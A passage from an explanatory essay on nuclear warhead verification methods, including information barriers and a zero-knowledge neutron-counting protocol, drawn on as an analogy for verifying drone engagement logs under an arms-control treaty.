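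Hoibraten (2011) describes a project between Britain and Norway as the first between a state with nuclear weapons and one without them on verifying the dismantlement of warheads. In a June 2009 exercise, they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector. They tested two information barriers that they had designed together (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). The warhead was imaginary, which let both sides work openly. Joint design is a good way to agree on what the device should do, but the inspector still needs to know that the device used in an inspection matches the design. Work on information barriers, and on how to give inspectors confidence in them, continued for years afterwards.

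### Taking the secret out of the device

In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston published a method that tries to avoid the problem by never measuring the secret. The host shines neutrons through the warhead onto a set of detectors, where some of the neutrons create visible bubbles. Suppose a detector would collect 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the way and 700 behind a genuine warhead. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads that detector with the missing 500. If the object is genuine, the detector ends up with about 1,200 bubbles, as if there had been no object. A fake that lets more neutrons through might give 1,350. The count typically varies by chance by about 35 (the square root of 1,200), so 1,350 would stand out.

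A dishonest host could load the detectors to match a fake. To deter this, the host must prepare several identical sets, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the object under test and which on a reference warhead the inspector already trusts. If a set loaded to match the fake is used on the reference warhead, the mismatch reveals the cheating. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

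Physicists tested the method with 5-centimetre cubes of aluminium and steel under a black cover in place of a warhead. When the cubes matched the reference pattern, the seven detectors showed a flat result that revealed nothing about the pattern. When the team reversed the pattern, or added or removed a steel cube, the detectors showed the difference clearly. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, because a matching pattern would produce a deviation as large as the one this swap caused about 1.3% of the time.

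Princeton University (2016) listed three problems that remained after the experiment: obtaining a real warhead and confirming that it is genuine, satisfying both sides with how the host safeguards the loaded detectors, and making sure it is safe to aim neutrons at real warheads.

Marleau and colleagues had already raised the first of these objections. Without a trusted reference, the method shows only that all the objects are the same, so they could all be empty containers. They also found that a failed test leaks secrets. In the extreme case, if the neutron source never came on, the detectors would show exactly what the host had loaded into them, and an inspector could work out the design from that. Even a slight misalignment could gradually reveal the design over many inspections. APS's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reported in 2015 that there had been relatively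 little progress since the 2014 paper, and little need for any, since no pending treaty required the equipment.

A proof about engagement logs avoids several of these difficulties. A computer can repeat a calculation in very little time, whereas a neutron measurement may take tens of minutes to hours. No equipment needs precise alignment, and a failed proof doesn't reveal any part of the record. Anyone can check a published proof made with modern methods, while the classic question-and-answer version convinces only the person asking the questions.

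Warhead inspectors have one important advantage, though, because the host can't change how plutonium absorbs and scatters neutrons, while a state that owns a drone controls most of the devices that write its log. The problem of the empty containers also has a close equivalent here, because 310 staged records can all agree with each other and pass every test in the program.

An information barrier might still help with the video, which zero-knowledge proofs handle badly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes small groups of computers that both sides would physically guard. These computers could process the complete recordings and report only how many showed the target clearly for at least 20 seconds. As with warheads, the army would worry about leaks and the examiner about a rigged program. Nobody has yet built and tested most of the equipment.

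The number of devices would also make verification harder. An information barrier for warheads has to work at a few dismantling sites, but an army might need glass boxes on thousands of drones. The treaty organization could borrow a step from the Glaser method, in which inspectors take home some of the detectors the host has prepared and test them. Taking apart 60 new glass boxes chosen at random would work as well as sampling 60 records, if examiners could recognize the tampering. After that, only seals and repeat visits would stop the army from altering the boxes it had kept.
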